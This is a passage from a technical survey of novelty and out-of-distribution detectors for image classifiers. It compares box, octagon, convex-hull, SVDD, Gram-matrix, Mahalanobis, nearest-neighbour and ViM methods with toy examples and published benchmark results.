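Like Fisher's method, a ball can miss a single neuron at 5.0, because the squared length is then about 99 + 25 = 124, well below the limit of about 160. A box catches that neuron, so checking both shapes would catch more than either does alone and would need only d + 1 extra numbers.

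For B's two neurons, the ball needs a radius of about 5.5 to cover the training vectors along the cloud's long direction. B is only 1.4 from the centre, so the ball accepts it.

Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective because neurons have different ranges and a ball has the same radius in every direction. In the toy network, the class 1 vectors have mean (0.40, 0.48), and the farthest vector is 0.12 from it. The ball therefore extends from 0.36 to 0.60 on the second neuron, although the recorded values only run from 0.45 to 0.51. It accepts (0.40, 0.37), which the box rejects. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation would help, and would turn the ball into an ellipsoid in the original coordinates.

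### SVDD and Deep SVDD

A ball that has to reach the farthest training vector depends heavily on that one vector. Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, lets some training vectors stay outside. It chooses the centre c and radius R that minimise

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \lVert v_i - c \rVert^2 - R^2\big).$$

With 100 vectors and ν = 0.05, each vector outside the ball adds 0.2 to the objective for every unit by which its squared distance from the center exceeds R². Reducing R² by 1 subtracts 1 from the objective and adds 0.2 for each vector outside, so shrinking the ball lowers the objective until five vectors are outside. The designer can therefore use ν to set the share of training vectors that the ball may exclude.

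SVDD usually replaces ordinary distances with ones based on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that the resulting boundary need not be convex in the original space. It could follow the narrow cloud around B, for example. But the computation grows at least with the square of the number of training vectors, and the detector has to keep every vector on or outside the boundary. With ν = 0.05 and 60,000 training vectors, it has to keep at least 3,000.

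Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD to avoid these costs. Their method keeps an ordinary ball but trains a network φ to place familiar inputs close to its centre. The simpler of their two versions minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights W small. The score of a new input is its squared distance from c. Deep SVDD needs no stored training vectors, but it does need a network of its own, whereas a box monitor reads the activations of an existing classifier.

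Training can reduce the distance term to zero by sending every input to c. Novel inputs then land there too, so the detector cannot separate them from familiar ones. Ruff and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen in two ways. If c is learned during training, the network can set all its weights to zero, so that every input gives the same output, and c can move to that output. If c is fixed but a hidden layer has offsets, training can set that layer's weights to zero and adjust the offsets until the constant output equals c. They therefore recommend networks without offsets and fix c at the mean output of the untrained network.

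*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that leaving out the offsets can produce worse features, and proposes training the network on randomly labelled classification tasks at the same time. The network cannot solve those tasks with a constant output, so it has to distinguish between inputs. Kueffner and colleagues get similar protection against constant outputs when they retrain a classifier to form tighter clusters, because their objective still rewards correct classification.

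*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists collapse among the main defects of Deep SVDD, and criticises it for choosing the centre and radius by rules of thumb. Even without collapse, the ball may fit badly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a learned ball with a large empty region, which can arise because training pulls vectors towards the centre without spreading them evenly. The detector accepts a novel input that lands in this region, just as it would accept one in an empty corner of a box.

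### Octagons

Octagons come from program analysis, which works out, without running a program, what values its variables can take. In *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, Miné gives the example of a variable a that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step i, so it stays between −i and i. Separate intervals for a and i cannot express this, but an octagon can because it also limits a − i and a + i.

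An octagon monitor records the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and of the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. With two neurons, these limits form a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name. With d neurons, there are 2d single limits and 2d(d − 1) pair limits, or 2d² in total. For a layer of 40 neurons, an octagon has 3,200 limits and a box has 80. For a layer of 512, an octagon has 524,288 and a box has 1,024.

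The four class 1 vectors of the toy network have sums between 0.75 and 1.00 and differences, first neuron minus second, between −0.15 and 0.04. The mixtures (0.30, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.45), which the box accepted, have differences of −0.18 and 0.07, so the octagon rejects both. But it also rejects (0.50, 0.51), a new vector that the box accepted, because its sum of 1.01 is just above the limit. This is a false alarm if the input belongs to class 1.

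The octagon catches B because the difference between B's coordinates is 2, and the largest difference among the training vectors is about 1.3. It misses A because two neurons are too few to reveal A's deviation. The sum of k of A's coordinates is 2√k standard deviations above average, so the sum of a pair is 2.8 standard deviations above, which is within the recorded limits of about 3.85.

Limits on triples of neurons would catch A. Its sum over any three neurons is 3.5 standard deviations above average, and for about 7% of the triples no training vector has a sum that high. But 100 neurons form 161,700 triples, each with eight combinations of plus and minus signs, so the shape would have 1.3 million limits. With 10,000 training vectors, a new vector of a familiar kind would break about 130 of them on average.

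### The 2020 comparison on MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues tried balls, octagons and boxes on the layer just before the output of their MNIST network. They also tried boxes on four layers. They conclude that boxes are better than octagons. Boxes on four layers detected more novelties than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. However, this comparison changes both the shape and the number of layers.

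An octagon always lies inside the box around the same vectors, so it rejects everything the box rejects. On a single layer, the octagons therefore had to catch every novelty that the boxes caught and repeat all their false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues likewise say that octagons may detect more novelties but also raise more false alarms. The boxes' better detection on four layers must have come from the extra layers, and octagons on those four layers would have caught at least as many novelties.

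The false alarms are better evidence against octagons than the running times are. The boxes on the four layers have 566 limits in total, while the octagon on the 40-neuron layer has 3,200. The boxes still raised fewer false alarms, even though they covered seven times as many neurons. The octagon has only about six times as many limits to check, so much of the sixtyfold difference in running time probably comes from the software.

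### Rotated boxes

A rotated box also uses intervals, but along different directions. The monitor multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights to get d new coordinates, then checks whether each one lies within its interval.

Principal component analysis is a common way to choose the directions. The first axis is the direction in which the training vectors vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the earlier ones. For B's two neurons, the first axis runs along the correlation and the second across it. The training vectors lie within about 0.9 of the centre along the second axis, but B is 1.4 away, so the monitor warns. This takes four limits, compared with eight for the octagon.

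A random rotation catches B only when one of its axes is within about 12 degrees of the narrow direction, which happens about a quarter of the time, but it nearly always catches A. The original box misses A because A's length of 20 is spread evenly over 100 axes, at 2.0 each. A random rotation keeps the length but spreads it unevenly, so about five of the new coordinates typically exceed 3.85 in size. The chance that none does is about 0.4%. Principal axes work equally well here, because independent neurons with equal variance vary equally in every direction, which makes their principal axes effectively random.

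Rotating the box does not raise the upper limit on false alarms, since the new box has the same number of intervals as the old one. But the new box also misses some distant vectors. For example, a vector with 2.0 on every rotated coordinate would pass, even though it is as far from the centre as A.

A box aligned with the principal axes can also fit the training data too closely. An ImageNet class with 1,300 training vectors in a layer of 2,048 neurons has at least 749 directions in which the training vectors do not vary. The box has zero width in those directions and would reject almost every new vector. The designer can avoid this by keeping only the axes with the most variation, but then the monitor can't detect deviations along the others.

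### Zonotopes and polyhedra

A zonotope is a more flexible shape that can also capture correlations between neurons. It contains every point that can be reached from its centre by adding between −1 and 1 times each vector in a list, called its generators. For B's two neurons, the generators (3.8, 3.8) and (0.6, −0.6) give a narrow shape along the correlation. B is outside because reaching it would take 1.67 times the second generator. A zonotope with one generator per dimension, all at right angles, is a rotated box, and extra generators can give it more sides.

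A convex polyhedron is more general still. It can have any number of limits of the form

$$\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_d v_d \le c,$$

with any weights α. Boxes, octagons and zonotopes are all special cases.

These shapes are used mainly to prove properties of networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) covers intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as ways to calculate what a network can do with a whole set of inputs at once. According to Miné, the memory needed for general polyhedra in program analysis grows exponentially in practice with the number of variables. Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes and polyhedra for their monitor but chose boxes after a preliminary study. They wanted a shape that was easy to resize, took little memory to store, and took little computation to build and check.

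A monitor also needs a way to choose the weights α. One could avoid the choice by setting a limit in every possible direction, just far enough out to include all the training vectors, which gives their convex hull.

### Why the convex hull rejects almost everything

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training vectors,

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

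To check a new vector, *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses linear programming to search for suitable weights. If there are none, the vector is outside the hull. In the toy network, the hull of class 1 is a triangle with three of the training vectors at its corners and (0.40, 0.48) inside. The triangle covers 41% of the box's area.

The hull lies inside every other convex shape that contains the training vectors. Since the ball rejects A and the octagon rejects B, the hull must reject both. But with many neurons, it also rejects almost all familiar vectors.

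The example with 100 neurons shows why. In the direction from the centre to a new familiar vector, the distances that the training vectors reach follow a standard normal distribution, so the largest of 10,000 is about 3.85. The new vector has a length of about 10. It can be a weighted average of the training vectors only if at least one of them reaches 10 in that direction, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10²³ for each vector. The hull therefore rejects practically every new familiar vector, yet it accepts C, which is unlike any of them.

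Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same effect in real activations. They used an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
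|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding coordinates can move images out of the hull but never into it, so the shares inside the hull for all 512 coordinates would be no higher than for 30. A monitor with one hull per class would do even worse, because each class hull lies inside the hull of all the training images.

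Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, the hull needs more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ samples to contain new points. For 100 dimensions, this is about 10¹³. The theorem describes the limit as the number of dimensions grows and is a poor guide to smaller cases. For 30 dimensions it gives only about 1,100, but in their experiment 50,000 CIFAR images were not enough.

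Even if activations vary in only a few ways, their convex hull may still need a lot of data. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and the hull needed exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grew. The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes a related point about data that lie at the edge of a shape. On a circle, for example, every new point is outside the hull of the earlier ones, even though the circle lies in only two dimensions.

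The hull can therefore work only if the activations lie in a flat space of few dimensions, or if the monitor first reduces them to perhaps ten coordinates. Being outside the hull is also weak evidence of novelty, since networks correctly classify most images that fall outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image test samples lie outside the training hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but only by a limited distance. A vector's distance from the hull may therefore be more useful than whether it is outside.

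### Tighter shapes need more data

The counting argument for boxes also applies to other shapes. If a shape has m limits in directions chosen in advance, a new familiar vector falls outside it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{m}{n+1}.$$

For the 40-neuron MNIST layer with 6,000 images per class, this gives 53% for an octagon and 1.3% for a box. The octagon's true rate is lower because a vector that breaks one pair limit often breaks several. The next table shows how many training vectors would guarantee an average false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 512 neurons.

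| Shape | Limits | Training vectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ball with a fixed centre | 1 | 19 |
| Box | 1,024 | about 20,000 |
| Octagon | 524,288 | about 10 million |
| Convex hull | one in every direction | over 10¹¹⁰ if the neurons are independent and normal |

The hull lies inside the octagon, which lies inside the box, so moving to a tighter shape can add false alarms but never remove them. The number of limits a shape has matters more than its volume. In the example with 100 neurons, the ball's volume is about 10¹⁸ times smaller than the box's, but the ball needs far less data because the training vectors have to determine only its centre and one radius.

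Enlarging an octagon would reduce its false alarms, as it does for a box, but the larger octagon would also accept some novel inputs that the original rejected. Another option is to keep the octagon's many limits and tolerate some violations, as with the exceedance scores in the previous section.

### The Gram-matrix detector

The Gram matrix detector from the previous section (Sastry and Oore, 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*) applies this approach to pairs of channels. For each pair in a convolutional layer, it multiplies the two channels' activations at every position in the image and adds up the products. These totals form the Gram matrix, whose diagonal entries are sums of squares because they pair each channel with itself.

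They also calculate versions that give more weight to strong activations. With $F_{is}$ as the activation of channel i at position s, the version of order p is

$$G^{(p)}_{ij} = \Big( \sum_s F_{is}^{\,p}\, F_{js}^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose two channels are both at 0.1 in 100 positions and 0 elsewhere. Their entry at order 1 is 1.0, the same as if both were at 1.0 in a single position. At order 10, the entry is 0.016 for the weak activations and still 1.0 for the strong ones. Sastry and Oore use all orders from 1 to 10 because they found that many tiny activations could make the entries of a novel image look ordinary.

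Each predicted class has its own min–max range for every entry. If a value falls outside its range, its deviation is the distance past the nearest bound, divided by that bound. If the range is 2 to 5, a value of 6 adds 0.2 and a value of 1 adds 0.5. The detector adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by that layer's average on held-out familiar images, and sums the results across layers. It warns when this sum exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

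The method can use so many bounds because this threshold allows for small violations, which are part of the normal score. With 512 channels and 5,000 training images per class, a familiar image could break about 53 of the order 1 bounds on average.

To save time, Sastry and Oore replaced the individual entries with the sum of each row of the matrix, and they report that this changed the results by less than 0.5%. The change matters more for the test points. If each channel has a single position, the individual products flag B but not A. With row sums, A is far out of range, because each of its rows adds up to 2.0 × 200 = 400, while the highest value among the training vectors is about 80. But B's rows add up to 0, well within the familiar range, because its squares and its negative product cancel.

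On far-OOD images, the detector beat every method it was compared with in 15 of 24 tests, matched the best in six and came second in three, even though two of those methods had their settings tuned on samples of the novel images. It did badly on near-OOD images. The table shows the share of novel images it caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using squares, pairs of different channels, or both. The individual results are for a ResNet, and the average is over all 24 tests, which used two types of network.

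| Familiar and novel images | Squares only | Pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 83.1% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 12.9% | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| Average of the 24 tests | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

The pairs added almost nothing. Each square involves only one channel, so most of the detector's success seems to come from adding up deviations of single channels, much as the exceedance distance does. Scaling the layers made a bigger difference; without it, the average fell from 95.7% to 90.4%. Pairs did help when Sastry and Oore measured deviations from the mean instead of from the minimum and maximum, raising the average from 86.6% to 90.1%. Limits on individual pairs might still do better, since the results for pairs used row sums, which can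 cancel out an anomaly like B.

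## Distance-based detectors

Unlike a ball, which has the same radius in every direction, the Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of how much the familiar vectors vary along it. For an activation vector v and familiar vectors with mean μ, the squared distance is

$$D^2(v) = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu),$$

where the covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. The formula is easier to interpret along the principal axes. If the vector deviates from the mean by $l_j$ along axis j, and the familiar vectors have variance $\lambda_j$ along it, then

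$$D^2(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term averages 1 on familiar vectors, so the total averages d.

B, at (1, −1), deviates by √2 along the narrow axis, where the variance is 0.05, so its squared distance is 2/0.05 = 40. The vector (1, 1) deviates just as far along the wide axis, but the variance there is 1.95, so its squared distance is only 2/1.95 ≈ 1. For A and C, the neurons are independent with variance 1, so the squared distance equals the squared length.

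| Vector | Squared distance | Limit that 95% of familiar vectors stay below |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 124 |
| B | 40 | 6 |
| (1, 1), on B's neurons | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 124 |

The vectors at a given distance from the mean form an ellipsoid. On B's neurons, the ellipse for the limit of 6 reaches 3.4 along the correlation and 0.55 across it. A and B are far outside their limits, but C gets the lowest possible score, which the detector treats as the most familiar. As with Fisher's statistic, a detector that also warned about unusually low scores would catch C, but the detectors in this section warn only about large distances.

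### One mean per class, one covariance for all

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for trained classifiers. They compute the mean activation vector $\mu_c$ of each class c, subtract from every training vector the mean of its class, and estimate one covariance matrix from all the differences together. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

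$$S(x) = \min_c \,(v(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v(x)-\mu_c).$$

The nearest class may differ from the class the network predicts. In the toy network, the input (0.63, 0.535) produced a vector inside the class 1 box, but the network predicted class 2, so the box monitor warned. A detector that uses the nearest class would not give that warning.

The shared covariance comes from a link to the softmax. If every class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, and all classes are equally common, the probability of class c is a softmax over the values

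$$-\tfrac{1}{2}D_c^2(v) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}v - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, like a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. But this term grows as the vector moves away from the origin, so the distance contains information about unfamiliarity that the softmax loses.

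This argument shows that normally distributed classes lead to a softmax classifier, but it doesn't show the converse. Lee and colleagues say only that the activations "might" be normal, and support this by reporting that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own predictions. However, accuracy mostly depends on the boundaries between classes, while novelty detection depends on how far each class extends in all the other directions.

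For ten classes and 512 neurons, the detector stores about 267,000 numbers, compared with about 10,000 for one box per class. Adding a class takes no retraining. The designer computes the new class's mean and averages its covariance into the shared one. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and adding the rest one by one. Their classifier separated old and new classes better than one that used ordinary distances or one that retrained only the output layer.

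### How much depended on tuning

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the novel images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the novel images, compared with 32.5% for the softmax baseline. Two additions raised this to 96.4%. The first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean and scores the altered image, which separated familiar and novel images more clearly in their experiments. The second computes the distance at several layers and adds the results using learned weights.

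Both additions need settings, and Lee and colleagues chose them using samples of the same novel images that they tested on. They also tried tuning without novel images, using images altered to fool the network instead. With this tuning, the share of house numbers caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, which was still twice the baseline.

Using several layers does not always help. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested the detector on BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. With only the last hidden layer, its average AUROC was 87%. Adding earlier layers reduced it to 56%, below the softmax baseline. Most later work uses only the last hidden layer.

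### When the classes are not equal ellipsoids

The nearest-mean score is suited to classes that each form a single cloud around their mean. If half the vectors of a class lie near (0.1, 0.1) and half near (0.9, 0.9), the mean is about (0.5, 0.5). A vector at the mean gets a distance of 0, although no familiar vector is close to it. Clustering each class first, as the box monitor does, would fix this case.

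Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the activation vectors of each class for normality and rejected it for every class. With thousands of vectors, such a test can reject normality even when the deviations are too small to matter. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, provide better evidence because they examined the size of the deviations in networks trained on ImageNet. If the activations were normal, vectors of one class would have nearly the same length, as in the example with 100 neurons, where the length is 10, give or take 0.7. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and extreme values were much more common than under a normal distribution.

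The shared covariance causes a separate problem when some classes vary more than others. For example, suppose a neuron's activations form two well-separated classes of equal size, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. To accept 95% of familiar inputs overall, the detector has to accept values up to 4.9 from either mean. It rejects 10% of the wide class but fewer than one in a million of the narrow class. It would also accept a novel input nearly five standard deviations from the narrow class's mean.

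Müller and Hein found signs of this in the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, those for the SwinV2 network came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With 50 test images per class, false alarms distributed at random would have come from about 920 classes.

A separate covariance for each class would avoid the averaging, but it usually needs too much data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the covariance matrix of one class over 512 neurons has directions with zero variance and no inverse. Even when an inverse exists, it can be misleading. With 100 neurons and 200 training vectors from a normal distribution, the training vectors have an average squared distance of 100, but new familiar vectors average about

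$$\frac{100 \times 200}{200 - 100 - 1} \approx 202.$$

A threshold set on the training vectors would reject nearly all new ones. With 10,000 training vectors, the average distance for new vectors is only 101. Pooling all classes to estimate a shared covariance reduces this error. With 512 neurons and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, the distances are only about 1% too large.

### Narrow directions and the relative distance

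Dividing by the variance makes the score very sensitive in directions where familiar vectors hardly vary. If their standard deviation along one axis is 0.001, a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. The detector catches B because of this sensitivity, but rounding errors or a slight change in image processing can also trigger a warning. Sun and colleagues point out that inverting the covariance can be numerically unstable too.

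Directions that carry no information about novelty also cause problems, because each adds about 1 to the score, however little the activations vary along it. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Novel images had clearly larger distances than familiar ones along the 120 axes with the most variation. Along the remaining axes, the distances were about the same for both, and their sum was large enough to hide much of the difference along the first 120.

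They reproduced the problem in a simulation with 1,024 independent coordinates. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1 on the first coordinate, novel vectors had means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation was 0.25. A novel vector is therefore typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class on the first coordinate, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the squared distance over all coordinates is 1,024 for familiar vectors, give or take 45, so the two groups overlap, and the AUROC was only 83%.

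Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = \min_c D_c^2(v) - D_0^2(v).$$

Here $D_0$ uses the mean and covariance of all training vectors regardless of class. Coordinates where the classes do not differ add nearly the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, this removed the effect of the 1,023 uninformative coordinates. The score was around 56 for novel vectors and around 0 for familiar ones, and the AUROC rose to 100%.

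The next table shows AUROC on real data for networks trained from scratch. In the genomics test, the network classifies DNA from 10 kinds of bacteria, and the novel DNA comes from 60 other kinds.

| Familiar and novel data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

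The relative distance was also steadier during training than the ordinary distance, whose AUROC on the genomics data dropped from 66% to 53% while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. An alternative is to keep only the axes with the most variation. On CIFAR-100, keeping 76 axes worked best, with an AUROC of 79.7%, but Ren and colleagues could find that number only by comparing results on the novel images.

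When they took a vision transformer trained on a larger collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, the relative distance reached 93.1%, below the ordinary distance's 94.4%. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

The subtraction can remove the deviations that would reveal a novel input. If all the training data belong to one class, the class and the background have the same mean and covariance, so every input gets a relative distance of 0. With several classes, deviations cancel in any direction where the classes do not differ. For example, if two classes differ only on one extra neuron, A's 100 deviating neurons add 400 to both distances, so the relative distance misses A entirely. It can miss B in the same way. The method suits novelties that differ from the known classes in the same ways as those classes differ from each other, which is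 more plausible for near-OOD images than for a damaged sensor. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are difficult to estimate.

### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein set out to explain why the Mahalanobis detector works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as well. On the novel images in NINCO, its FPR95 was 58% with the SwinV2 network (87.1% ImageNet accuracy) but only 31% with a vision transformer (84.5% accuracy).

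Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the length of the activation vectors. In the SwinV2 network, distances were small for short vectors and large for long ones, whether the images were familiar or novel. The average length also differed a lot between classes, and any short vector tends to be close to the mean of some class with short vectors. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors of novel images and got worse when they shortened them. In the transformer where detection worked better, lengths varied about as much as expected under a normal distribution.

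Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to each new vector:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the SwinV2 network, the share of NINCO images missed fell from 58% to 31%, and false alarms came from 728 classes instead of 634. Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalising also improved the relative distance, but only from 41.8% to 38.9%, so the simpler score was then better. The relative distance did better on near-OOD data only when the vectors kept their original lengths.

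The change also fixed a weakness of the original detector, which often accepted images of a single colour because they produce small activations. Müller and Hein tested both detectors on 17 kinds of such synthetic images and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted more than 10% of one kind. On three networks, the original detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

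Normalising made the results worse on three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose activation lengths were already well-behaved, and the third was an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Dividing by the length also discards what makes A unusual, as discussed in a later section.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid assumptions about the shape of a class by keeping the training vectors themselves. Sun and colleagues compute the distance from the new vector to every stored vector and use the distance to the k-th nearest, $v_{(k)}$, as the score:

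$$r_k(v) = \lVert v - v_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The method needs no class labels, means or covariances. It accepts a vector if enough training vectors are nearby, so the accepted region can have any shape, and it can have holes or consist of several separate pieces. For the class with vectors near (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), a vector at (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.57 from both groups, so the detector can reject it.

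To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measures the distance from each reference vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of 5% with 50,000 vectors, the threshold is the 47,500th distance. Using held-out images to set the threshold would be safer, because the network may place training images closer together than new ones.

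The next table shows the method's results on the test points, with 100 independent neurons, 10,000 training vectors and k = 50. The distances are between unnormalised vectors.

| Vector | Average squared distance to a training vector | Squared distance to the 50th nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | about 140 |
| A | 500 | about 400 |
| C | 100 | about 67 |

The average squared distance from A to the training vectors is 500, the sum of A's squared length (400) and that of a typical training vector (100), so A is far from all of them. On B's two neurons, the 50th nearest training vector is about 1.0 from B but about 0.07 from (1, 1), so the detector catches B too.

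C sits in an empty region at the centre of the data, but it is closer to the training vectors than they are to each other. In 100 dimensions, a typical training vector is about 10 from the centre, and two of them point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they are about 14 apart. A nearest-neighbour detector therefore flags a vector in a hole only if the hole is large compared with the usual gaps between training vectors.

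Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. Novel images tended to produce shorter vectors than familiar ones, so their distances could be smaller. Dividing each vector by its length before measuring distances reduced FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points, so their recommended detector always normalises. Müller and Hein found that novel vectors aren't shorter in every network, so a gain this large is unlikely to be typical.

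### Choosing k

With k = 1, a single unusual training vector makes everything near it look familiar. A larger k reduces this effect but treats small familiar groups as novel. For example, if a class has only 30 training images and k = 50, the 50th neighbour always belongs to another class.

Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They used 50 for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training images in a class), 200 for CIFAR-100 (40%) and 1,000 for ImageNet (more than three quarters). If an ImageNet image's neighbours all come from one class, the 1,000th is on the far side of that class. The score then depends more on the position and width of the whole class than on local detail, so the method is closer to a distance from class means than its description suggests. Averaging the distances to the k nearest vectors instead of using the k-th distance made little difference.

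k also determines how many bad reference vectors the detector can tolerate. Suppose the 10,000 training vectors include copies of A by mistake. With k = 50, ten copies change little, because A's 50th neighbour is still an ordinary vector far away. With 100 copies, A's 50th neighbour is another copy of A, so the distance is 0 and the detector accepts A.

A hundred copies of A in the reference data also defeat the Mahalanobis distance. They barely move the mean, but they raise the variance in A's direction from 1 to about 5, so A's squared distance falls from 400 to 79, below the average for familiar vectors. With ten copies, it would be about 285, and the detector would still warn. Lee and colleagues tested a milder kind of contamination by assigning random labels to part of the CIFAR-10 training set. The Mahalanobis detector continued to work well, while the softmax baseline did not. However,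 wrong labels only move familiar images between classes and do not add novel images to the reference data.

### Memory and search

The main practical drawback of a nearest-neighbour detector is that it has to store all the reference vectors instead of a fixed-size summary. For ImageNet, that means 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each. These 2.6 billion numbers take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, whereas the Mahalanobis detector needs only about 6 million numbers for the same layer. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that operators also have to maintain a search index as the reference data change.

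A random sample of the training vectors is often enough for nearest-neighbor detection. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced k proportionally, from 1,000 to 10. On a network trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls images of the same class together, average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The time per image, including the network's forward pass, fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, about the same as for the softmax baseline. The Mahalanobis detector took 28 milliseconds on that network. Sampling is riskier when some classes are rare, because a 1% sample would keep only about one vector from a familiar group of 100 images.

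In their experiments, the nearest-neighbour detector did better than the Mahalanobis distance on average, but not on every kind of novel image. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 28% of house numbers and 48% of scenes, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% and 84%. On ImageNet, their average AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance was 55%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they included early layers, so the choice of layers may explain part of the gap. Müller and Hein, who used only the last hidden layer, found that the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on average, even before normalising.

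### The residual in ViM

The methods so far measure distance from training vectors or class means. Wang and colleagues instead measure distance from a flat subspace that contains most of the variation in the training data. The reason, according to *In or Out?* (2023), is that meaningful activations are thought to lie in a few main directions, while novel inputs should also produce activations outside them.

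The method first moves the origin to a point where the logits need no offsets. It then finds the D directions along which the training vectors have the largest average squares. For a new vector v, measured from that origin, it removes the part that lies in those directions and takes the length of what remains:

$$\text{Residual}(v) = \lVert R^\top v \rVert,$$

where the columns of R are the remaining d − D directions. Wang and colleagues used D = 1,000 for layers of more than 1,500 neurons and D = 512 for smaller ones. A layer of 2,048 neurons therefore has 1,048 directions left for the residual. The results changed little over a wide range of D.

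Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual does not scale the deviation along each direction by that direction's variance. A direction with very little variance therefore cannot dominate the score, but larger variations in the other leftover directions can mask a deviation along it.

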